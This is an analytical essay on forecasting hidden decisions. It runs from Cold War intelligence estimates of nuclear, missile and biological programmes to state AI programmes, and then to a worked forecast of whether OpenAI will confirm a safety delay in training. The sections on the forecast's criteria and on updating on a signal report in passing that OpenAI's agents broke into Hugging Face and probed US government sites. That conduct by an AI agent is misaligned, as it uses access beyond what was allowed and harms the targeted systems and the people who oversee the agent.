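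| Soviet long-range missiles | February 1960: 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | About four | False alarm about intention |
| Chinese atomic bomb | August 1964: test site nearly ready, but a test more likely after the end of the year | Tested on 16 October 1964 | Small miss about capability |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1970s and 1980s: suspicion of a banned programme, little idea of its size | A defector revealed a huge programme in 1989 | Miss about both |
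| Indian nuclear tests | Spring 1998: no warning of a test | Tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 | Miss about intention |
| Iraqi weapons | October 2002: has chemical and biological weapons and is rebuilding its nuclear programme | No stockpiles and no active nuclear programme | False alarm about both |

The first American estimate, in October 1946, was that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how further analysis made the estimate worse. By December 1947 analysts doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953, and five days before the first Soviet test they still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. British intelligence came closer, predicting January 1951. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would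 never succeed, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

The analysts relied too heavily on their belief that the Soviets were short of uranium ore. The United States and its allies controlled most of the known high-grade ore, and Western export controls covered the equipment for processing it. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in East Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which can separate uranium metal from its ore. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors, but then decided that they lacked the ore to supply them. The Soviets were mining lower-grade ore in the Urals that was good enough.

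Genuine inside information may have made forecasts less accurate. The 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, cites a report that slow progress in 1947 had seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership. The report may well have been true, but the Soviets still tested a bomb in 1949.

With missiles, by contrast, the analysts overestimated Soviet strength. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and could have built many more. Analysts assumed it would, partly because they thought overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it, as the CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes. Soviet leaders had instead decided to wait for a better missile. In September 1961, satellite photographs let the Americans cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

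Satellite photographs also helped in China's case. In August 1964, they convinced analysts that Lop Nor, in the country's far west, was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. The analysts expected the test itself to come later because they thought China was short of nuclear material. On 29 September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, announced that China might test soon, and it did so 17 days later. A thesis, *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs*, counts this among the failures. That is fair to say of the date analysts expected in August, but it doesn't take Rusk's warning into account.

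### Capability and intention

Nobody doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb, so analysts only had to estimate when he could build one. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so by the 1990s analysts mainly had to judge whether its leaders would choose to test again. In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at the test site, and diplomats persuaded India to stop. Three years later Indian engineers hid their work from the satellites, and American officials learned of the tests from India's announcement. The party that had just taken power had said in its manifesto that it would exercise the option to introduce nuclear weapons, but analysts expected it to behave like its predecessors, much as forecasters of China's 2022 congress expected Xi to keep to the retirement age.

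After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than intelligence agencies had believed. That mistake gave analysts a reason to assume the worst in 2002, and it probably contributed to their overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Gareth Porter, an investigative journalist, also blames a policy climate in which people took active Iraqi weapons programmes for granted.

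*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) provides the best record of scored judgements about intention. It covers nearly 200 American assessments of whether foreign countries meant to get nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were right overall, though accuracy changed sharply over time. Always answering "no" would have been right 63% of the time, according to counts in the study's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*.

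| Years | Assessments | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 43 | 49% | 18 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 156 | 87% | 8 | 13 |

In the 1950s analysts often thought countries had nuclear ambitions when they didn't, while in the 1960s they more often missed real ambitions. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, the appendix's scores for the two periods come to 0.76 and 0.29, using a slightly different list of which countries sought weapons and when. Saying 50% every time would score 0.5, so the early assessments were worse than that. Of the 14 things analysts called certain in 1957 and 1958, 6 happened. In the 1960s, 29 of 31 did.

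Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. The Corona satellite programme, which began just before accuracy rose, is another possible cause, but accuracy improved most for Japan and America's European allies, which Corona did not target, and fell for Israel, which it did. The evidence is weaker than nearly 200 cases would suggest, because the agencies assessed the same countries repeatedly. West Germany and Japan alone account for 40 of the assessments, and the agencies could be right every time about a country that never sought a bomb.

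### Buildings are easier to find than decisions

The agencies often located large sites. In 1946 they learned of a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, from a German physicist who had been there for a job interview. A letter from the German who ran the uranium work there, postmarked Elektrostal, confirmed it. A July 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive mentions a finished plant, apparently for extracting plutonium, but gives mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb.

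Finding a building doesn't reveal its purpose, either. American satellites photographed a building in the Syrian desert for about two years before pictures from inside it showed in 2007 that it was a nuclear reactor.

The Soviet biological programme had many sites and employed tens of thousands of people, but much of it operated under the cover of a civilian organisation whose laboratories could plausibly have been making vaccines. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people and raised Western suspicions, but the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

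### Famous failures distort the record

Political scientists and journalists study disasters much more than routine successes, writes Alex Bollfrass in Good Authority, a political science site. He compared Cold War estimates of nuclear programmes from several countries and calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European estimates were wrong half the time. The American agencies cannot easily establish how accurate they were because, as Friedman (2014) points out in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, they had never systematically measured their accuracy and mostly held reviews after conspicuous errors.

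Researchers disagree about whether underestimates or overestimates of nuclear programmes are more common. Bollfrass finds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. But *Misunderestimation* (2006), which covers 16 states, finds that the United States overestimated far more often than it underestimated. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, likewise concludes that most forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were too pessimistic, especially those from independent experts. The findings probably differ partly because the studies count different things. If a country abandons its programme, every earlier forecast of when it would have a bomb becomes an overestimate, even if analysts had judged its technical progress correctly.

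Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and those that relied heavily on imports, and more accurate where international inspectors had access. This is discouraging for estimates of state AI programmes, because a national AI effort can be enormous, China's has relied heavily on imported chips, and no inspectors visit either country's data centres.

### What a state AI programme exposes

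| Signal | What outsiders can learn | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Where a large data centre is going up | Whether it is for AI, and who will use it |
| Power and heat | Roughly how much computing a site could hold | What the computers are doing |
| Chip purchases | How many chips a country could have | Where smuggled or resold chips ended up |
| Procurement notices | What the state buys openly | Classified contracts |
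| Hiring and publications | Who works on which problems | What secret teams have achieved |

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts continuously. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, so even the number of places to look is uncertain by about a factor of four. The estimate also probably leaves out many data centres in China.

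Satellites can show construction, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers them unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from ordinary ones. Power use is ambiguous too, because smelters and chemical plants also run day and night. Combining the two signals helps, because a data centre disguised as a warehouse would use far more electricity than a real warehouse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also checking suppliers' records, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. It warns that sites under water, or with very good security, would still be hard to find.

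Studies that measured these signals in 2025 produced some very wide ranges. Epoch AI collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States had roughly 75% of their computing power and China 15%. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so China's true share could be quite different, particularly if Chinese owners disclose less. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the chips were similar to the H100, 10,000 of them would fit in a single 10-megawatt site, while 300,000 would need 300 megawatts.

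Procurement notices are more precise but cover less. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military had published in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Neither source covers much of the most sensitive work, which both countries would keep out of public notices.

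Publications can reveal a research effort early. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* used scientific papers to show that China was actively researching general AI, with the largest concentration around Beijing. A sudden stop in publication can also reveal a research effort. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

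### The surprise at DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

Most of the evidence was already public. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published a paper on the model underlying R1, reporting that training had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and that the final run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. A Hoover Institution study later traced about 200 researchers through DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Anyone who assumed that China depended on Western-trained talent could have checked that assumption before January.

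As with the Soviet bomb, some outsiders had relied too heavily on export controls to hold a rival back. DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the rules tightened, so its success doesn't show that the controls were useless. Outsiders also disagreed about how many chips it had. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, around 25 times the number in the paper. That estimate covered the company's whole stock, while the paper's figure covered a single training run, and people who confused the two came away with very different ideas of what the model had cost.

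DeepSeek was also a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, so its success was weak evidence of a secret state programme. On the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder attended a meeting with China's premier, which suggests that the government was interested in the company but not that it was running DeepSeek.

### Does China have a central programme for general AI?

Researchers disagree about whether the Chinese state is running a concerted programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top-priority project in the party's increasingly centralised technology planning. One piece of evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry.

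Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes America as obsessed with AGI and China as pursuing several goals at once. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic.

People can read the same documents and reach different conclusions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* says that China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions what may be AGI in less than half a sentence of its 140 pages. Another commenter considers the Chinese phrase ambiguous and warns against relying on a machine translation.

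Public evidence clearly shows that AI is a high priority for the Chinese state, but there is much weaker evidence of a single, centrally run project to build AGI. Officials talk more about automating industry, and leading Chinese labs have far less money than their American rivals. A secret project remains possible, since the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme behind civilian institutions. But training the most capable models would require a great many advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and companies there would probably notice if the state took them.

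If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to build AGI, their response may start such a race. The Wire China reports that the wish to beat China to AGI was a significant motive for American AI policy under President Biden, including its chip export controls.

The United States and China both publicise some of their AI programmes. In November 2025 President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science. A month later China launched an AI system that conducts research on its national supercomputing network, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). Governments publicise such projects for prestige, so forecasters shouldn't treat them as typical of what states build.

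### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the press revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, had secretly asked leading labs to pause research in which AI looks for weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer.

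Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic paused its AI-powered cryptography work in October, according to one source, and Google's came to a standstill in November. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused too, and on 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The public therefore learned of Anthropic's pause about two months after it began, and of Google's probably a few weeks after.

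Official statements did little to confirm the story. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). Three days later the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This is not quite a denial that it had asked for a pause in one field. Sam Altman came closest to confirming the story when he said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking research. VandeHei notes that it is unclear whether every lab complied.

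An attentive outsider could have expected the NSA to step in at some point. The US government had tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s. In April 2026, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the agency was already using Anthropic's strongest model. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes an executive order, in place by June, that set up a classified process for testing models' hacking skills and let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers. The same month, the government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. None of this indicated when the agency would act or that it would ask for a pause. Watching for a sudden silence, as Flyorov did, could have misled outsiders, because Anthropic had recently published papers on a different branch of cryptography.

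The request probably leaked because at least three companies had to cooperate, and some of their researchers resented it. A similar decision about the NSA's own research might have stayed secret for decades. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, but he doesn't name them. If so, outsiders know about only some of the cases and can't yet calculate how often the government intervenes.

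### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear test leaves evidence that outsiders can detect. On 9 September 1949, eleven days after the first Soviet test, the CIA's director told Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific (Burr, 2019). The American detection network had been running routinely only since that spring, according to the National Security Archive. Without it, the CIA's analysts might have kept predicting a Soviet bomb for 1953 long after the Soviets had one.

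Training a powerful AI model produces no fallout or shock wave, and a state can use the resulting computer file for years without telling anyone. Analysts may therefore never find out whether their forecasts were right, which would keep them from learning from their errors in the way Miller believes the American agencies did after the 1950s.

AI is also much more useful to civilians than a bomb is, and companies build most of it. If outsiders find a giant data centre, it will usually be a commercial one, and the state can gain a new capability just by buying access, as the US government often does. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers in August, a month after their public release. One part of the forecast is therefore easier than it was for nuclear weapons, because the best commercial models give a rough minimum for what the American state can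 use. Outsiders know much less about how it has changed those models, which safeguards it has removed and what it uses them for.

Finally, a country either has a working bomb or it doesn't, whereas experts don't agree on what would count as AGI. Two forecasters with identical information about a Chinese laboratory could therefore disagree about whether it had succeeded.

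## How should an outsider build a forecast of a hidden AI decision?

Suppose that in December 2026 an outsider wants to know whether OpenAI will publicly confirm by 30 June 2027 that it has delayed a major training run for safety reasons. There are few past cases, but the outsider can still give a probability that others can check and eventually score.

### Write the question before the forecast

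On 18 August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run "remains on hold" while it tested its safeguards. That publicly confirms a delayed run, so a judge who read the question literally could resolve it Yes today. The same would be true of a question about Anthropic, which announced in November that it had put off pretraining its next model.

The outsider presumably wants to know about a new delay, so the criteria should say so:

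- The delay begins on or after 1 January 2027.
- For at least 14 days, it holds up either the pretraining of OpenAI's next flagship model or a reinforcement-learning run that the company describes as its largest.
- OpenAI gives safety, security or alignment as the main reason.
- The company, a named executive or an official filing confirms the delay by 30 June 2027. Anonymous press reports do not count.

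If OpenAI says in February that the run it put on hold last summer still hasn't started, the question resolves Yes under the loose wording and No under the strict wording.

The 14-day minimum would exclude a repeat of OpenAI's September pause, which lasted about ten days. The criteria rely on the company's stated reason because outsiders can rarely establish the real one. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that the break-in had shown how urgent they were. A question that required an incident to have caused the delay could easily have ended in a dispute.

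### Count past cases

The simplest starting estimate assumes that delays happen at a constant average rate. If there have been r delays a month, the chance of at least one in the next t months is

1 − e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. One case in twelve months gives r = 0.083. Over the six months from January to June, rt is 0.5 and the chance is 39%.

Deciding what to count is harder. Under the strict criteria, OpenAI has one known case, the run it put on hold last summer. OpenAI's two-week pause was part of the same slowdown, so including it would be double counting. Anthropic's delayed pretraining is another case. Its summer pauses probably don't qualify, because they affected only its higher-risk training environments. Axios reported that some of those environments were still paused in September.

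| What the outsider counts | Cases | Months | Chance of at least one in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major delays at OpenAI since January 2024 | 1 | 36 | 15% |
| Major delays at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI since January 2026 | 2 | 48 (12 for each lab) | 22% |
| Major delays at OpenAI since January 2026 | 1 | 12 | 39% |
| Major delays at OpenAI since July 2026 | 1 | 6 | 63% |
| Any training pause at OpenAI since January 2026 | 2 | 12 | 63% |

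The last row is for a looser question, about pauses of any size. The other four are all defensible answers to the strict question, yet they range from 15% to 63%.

Counting from 2024 includes two and a half quiet years that may be a poor guide to 2027. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown in August might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model over its hacking ability. Counting from July 2026 could make the rate look too high, because the outsider would be choosing that date knowing that a delay soon followed. Adding other labs provides more data, but Google DeepMind and xAI may be less willing to delay a run, or to admit it. A reasonable starting point is 30%, about halfway between the 22% and 39% in the two middle rows.

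The rate is probably not constant. Most known pauses followed incidents, and incidents come in bursts. For the same average number of delays, bursts leave more half-years without any, so 30% would be a little high. But more capable models could raise the rate, which would make 30% too low.

### Update on a signal

The count leaves out what OpenAI has said about its plans. In late September, the company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

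Bayes' rule shows how far such a signal should move the forecast. The outsider multiplies the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the event is going to happen divided by its probability if the event is not going to happen.

Ideally, the ratio would come from a record of similar statements and what followed them, but only part of that record exists. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's promise in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" on safety until the field agreed on shared standards. The company paused again a month later. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in September, about two months before Anthropic announced its delay. But nobody seems to have counted how often labs talk about slowing down without then doing so.

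So the outsider has to guess. Suppose a lab makes such a statement before 75% of the half-years in which it delays a major run and 50% of those in which it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.50 = 1.5. A 30% chance of a delay means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.64, a probability of 39%.

A much higher ratio would be hard to justify. OpenAI gave no date for the next pause and did not say it would be long enough to meet the strict criteria. It has since stopped training its frontier models on the live internet, which should prevent some of the incidents that lead to pauses.

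### Allow for disclosure

The chance that a question about any hidden decision resolves Yes is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it becomes public before the deadline.

The whole disclosure discount shouldn't be applied in the OpenAI example, because the count includes only delays that labs disclosed. The 39% is therefore already the chance of a delay that OpenAI eventually confirms, and the remaining risk is that it confirms the delay too late. Labs have usually disclosed pauses within days or weeks. Condon's report shows that OpenAI announced a pause within about a week, apparently the same September pause that it described more fully in late October.

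If the lag is a month, a delay that begins in June will come out too late to count. About five sixths of the delays would remain, so the forecast falls to 39% × 5/6, or about 33%.

The chance that OpenAI delays a run, whether or not it confirms the delay, could be much higher. If it confirms only half of its delays, then delays happen twice as often as confirmed ones, and the chance of at least one in six months is about 63%. That figure is the relevant one for someone who cares about the lab's behaviour, while 33% is the relevant one for someone betting on the question.

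### What silence is worth

When no report appears, the outsider should lower the estimate that something happened, but often not by much. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of delaying a run in a given half-year, and a 50% chance of disclosing the delay if it does. Out of 100 such half-years, 30 contain a delay and 15 of those become public. That leaves 85 silent half-years, of which 15 contain a hidden delay, so silence lowers the probability from 30% to about 18%. In general, with a prior p and a disclosure chance d, the probability after silence is

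p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Silence lowers the probability to 4% if the lab discloses 90% of its delays, but only slightly, to 28%, if it discloses 10%.

Silence also lowers the forecast on the question itself, because less time is left for a confirmation. If the forecast starts at 33% and nothing comes out, it should fall to about 21% by the end of March and about 8% by the end of May.

### When to trust a market price

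If many people are trading a contract with the same wording and deadline as the forecast question, its price should usually replace the outsider's own estimate. In Dominus's analysis, 442 of 527 sets of forecasts scored worse than the market price the forecasters could see. An outsider who disagrees with a busy market should be able to name a fact the traders have missed.

Skilled forecasters do sometimes have such a reason. Good Judgment says its superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance before one Federal Reserve meeting, while the market stayed in the low 90s. It also says that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards expecting the Fed to stop raising rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose the examples. The benefit on the rate cut was also tiny, since a correct forecast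 of 92% has a Brier score of 0.013, where 0 is perfect, while a wrong forecast of 100% scores 2.

Forecasters have reason to discount Kalshi's contract on whether any major AI company would pause research for safety reasons. Its wording is far broader than the strict criteria, and it covers only four labs and expires before 2027. Trading was also thin. A saved copy of Kalshi's page from early 2026 shows about $27,000 traded since December 2024, and other records show less. The copy of the rules on Solflare bans trading by the labs' employees and by anyone else with private information about a pause.

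The market price of 10% in early June 2026 may have reflected little more than the base rate. At that point the public knew of no such pause at any of the four labs. With no past cases, the constant-rate formula gives 0%, which is too confident, so forecasters sometimes add half a case. Half a case in the 29 months since January 2024 gives an 11% chance of a pause in the remaining seven months.

A thin market with the right wording deserves some weight. One way to combine its price with the outsider's own estimate is to raise each forecast's odds to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If the market price were 50% and the outsider's estimate were 33%, giving the price a quarter of the weight would produce 37%, and giving it nine tenths would produce 48%. The outsider has to choose the weights by judging how much the traders are likely to know. A sudden jump in a thin market may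 reflect a leak, which would justify a higher weight.

### Combine several forecasts

Suppose three people answer the strict question with 20%, 35% and 60%. Their average is 38%. If OpenAI confirms a delay, the three have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the combined forecast scores 0.76. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.35 and 0.29. The combined forecast is better by 0.054 either way, which is twice the variance of the three forecasts. Averaging therefore helps more when forecasters disagree more. If they disagree at all, the combined forecast always beats their average score, though it doesn't necessarily beat the best forecaster's.

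Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all three people believed the same inaccurate article, their average will be wrong in the same direction.

It also matters who is in the group. In a tournament for AI systems in early 2026, Metaculus tested teams of different sizes, choosing the best performers first. On a scale where zero means matching professional forecasters' accuracy, the top system scored −4.5 alone and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, with scores levelling off at around 50 members. A few good forecasters seem to provide most of the benefit of a group, though the differences among the small teams were mostly noise.

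### How good are AI forecasters at this?

AI systems are now close to the best humans at forecasting general questions. The Metaculus tournament compared a team of leading AI systems with ten professional forecasters, chosen for their strong records on the site, on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could easily be luck. The AI team had clearly lost in the second quarter of 2025, when it scored −20.03.

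For yes-or-no questions, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. The AI team did better on numerical questions than on yes-or-no questions like the one about OpenAI, though the samples were small. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI system Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench questions taken from forecasting sites, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that as of May, AI models on Metaculus were approaching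 the accuracy of the site's ordinary crowd but still far behind its professionals.

None of these results measures skill on opaque decisions. The Metaculus tournament included some, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March 2026, but did not score them separately. ForecastBench splits its results only by whether questions were generated from data series or taken from forecasting sites. Either organisation could label the questions that depend on a private decision and rescore its existing forecasts, which would be much cheaper than running a new tournament.

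There is some reason to expect AI systems to do worse on such questions. Metaculus instructed its own systems to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice on most questions, and it would have worked for lab pauses throughout 2025, but in the summer of 2026 it would have made a system slow to adjust its forecasts once labs had started pausing.

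For the OpenAI question, an outsider could sensibly give the strict criteria to several strong AI systems and average their answers with the outsider's own forecast. Systems that search the same news are likely to share errors, so agreement among five of them should count for much less than agreement among five independent forecasters.

### Test the weakest inputs

The forecast of 33% depends on three uncertain numbers. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

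| Input | Value used | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 15% | 17% | 63% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio of OpenAI's statement | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 3 | 47% |
| Chance of confirmation in time | 83% | 50% | 20% | 95% | 37% |

The forecast is about 8% with all three inputs at their low values and about 79% with all three at their high values. The starting probability matters most, and it is even less certain than the table shows. With only one case in twelve months, the 95% confidence interval for the true six-month chance runs from about 1% to 94%.

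The outsider should therefore publish the count and the criteria along with the 33%, so that readers who would count differently can substitute their own starting point. Small errors in the other inputs worsen the forecast only slightly. If the true chance is 25%, stating 33% adds about 0.01 to the expected Brier score, where lower is better. If delays have become as frequent as the count since July implies, and the true chance is therefore 60%, the same forecast adds about 0.15.
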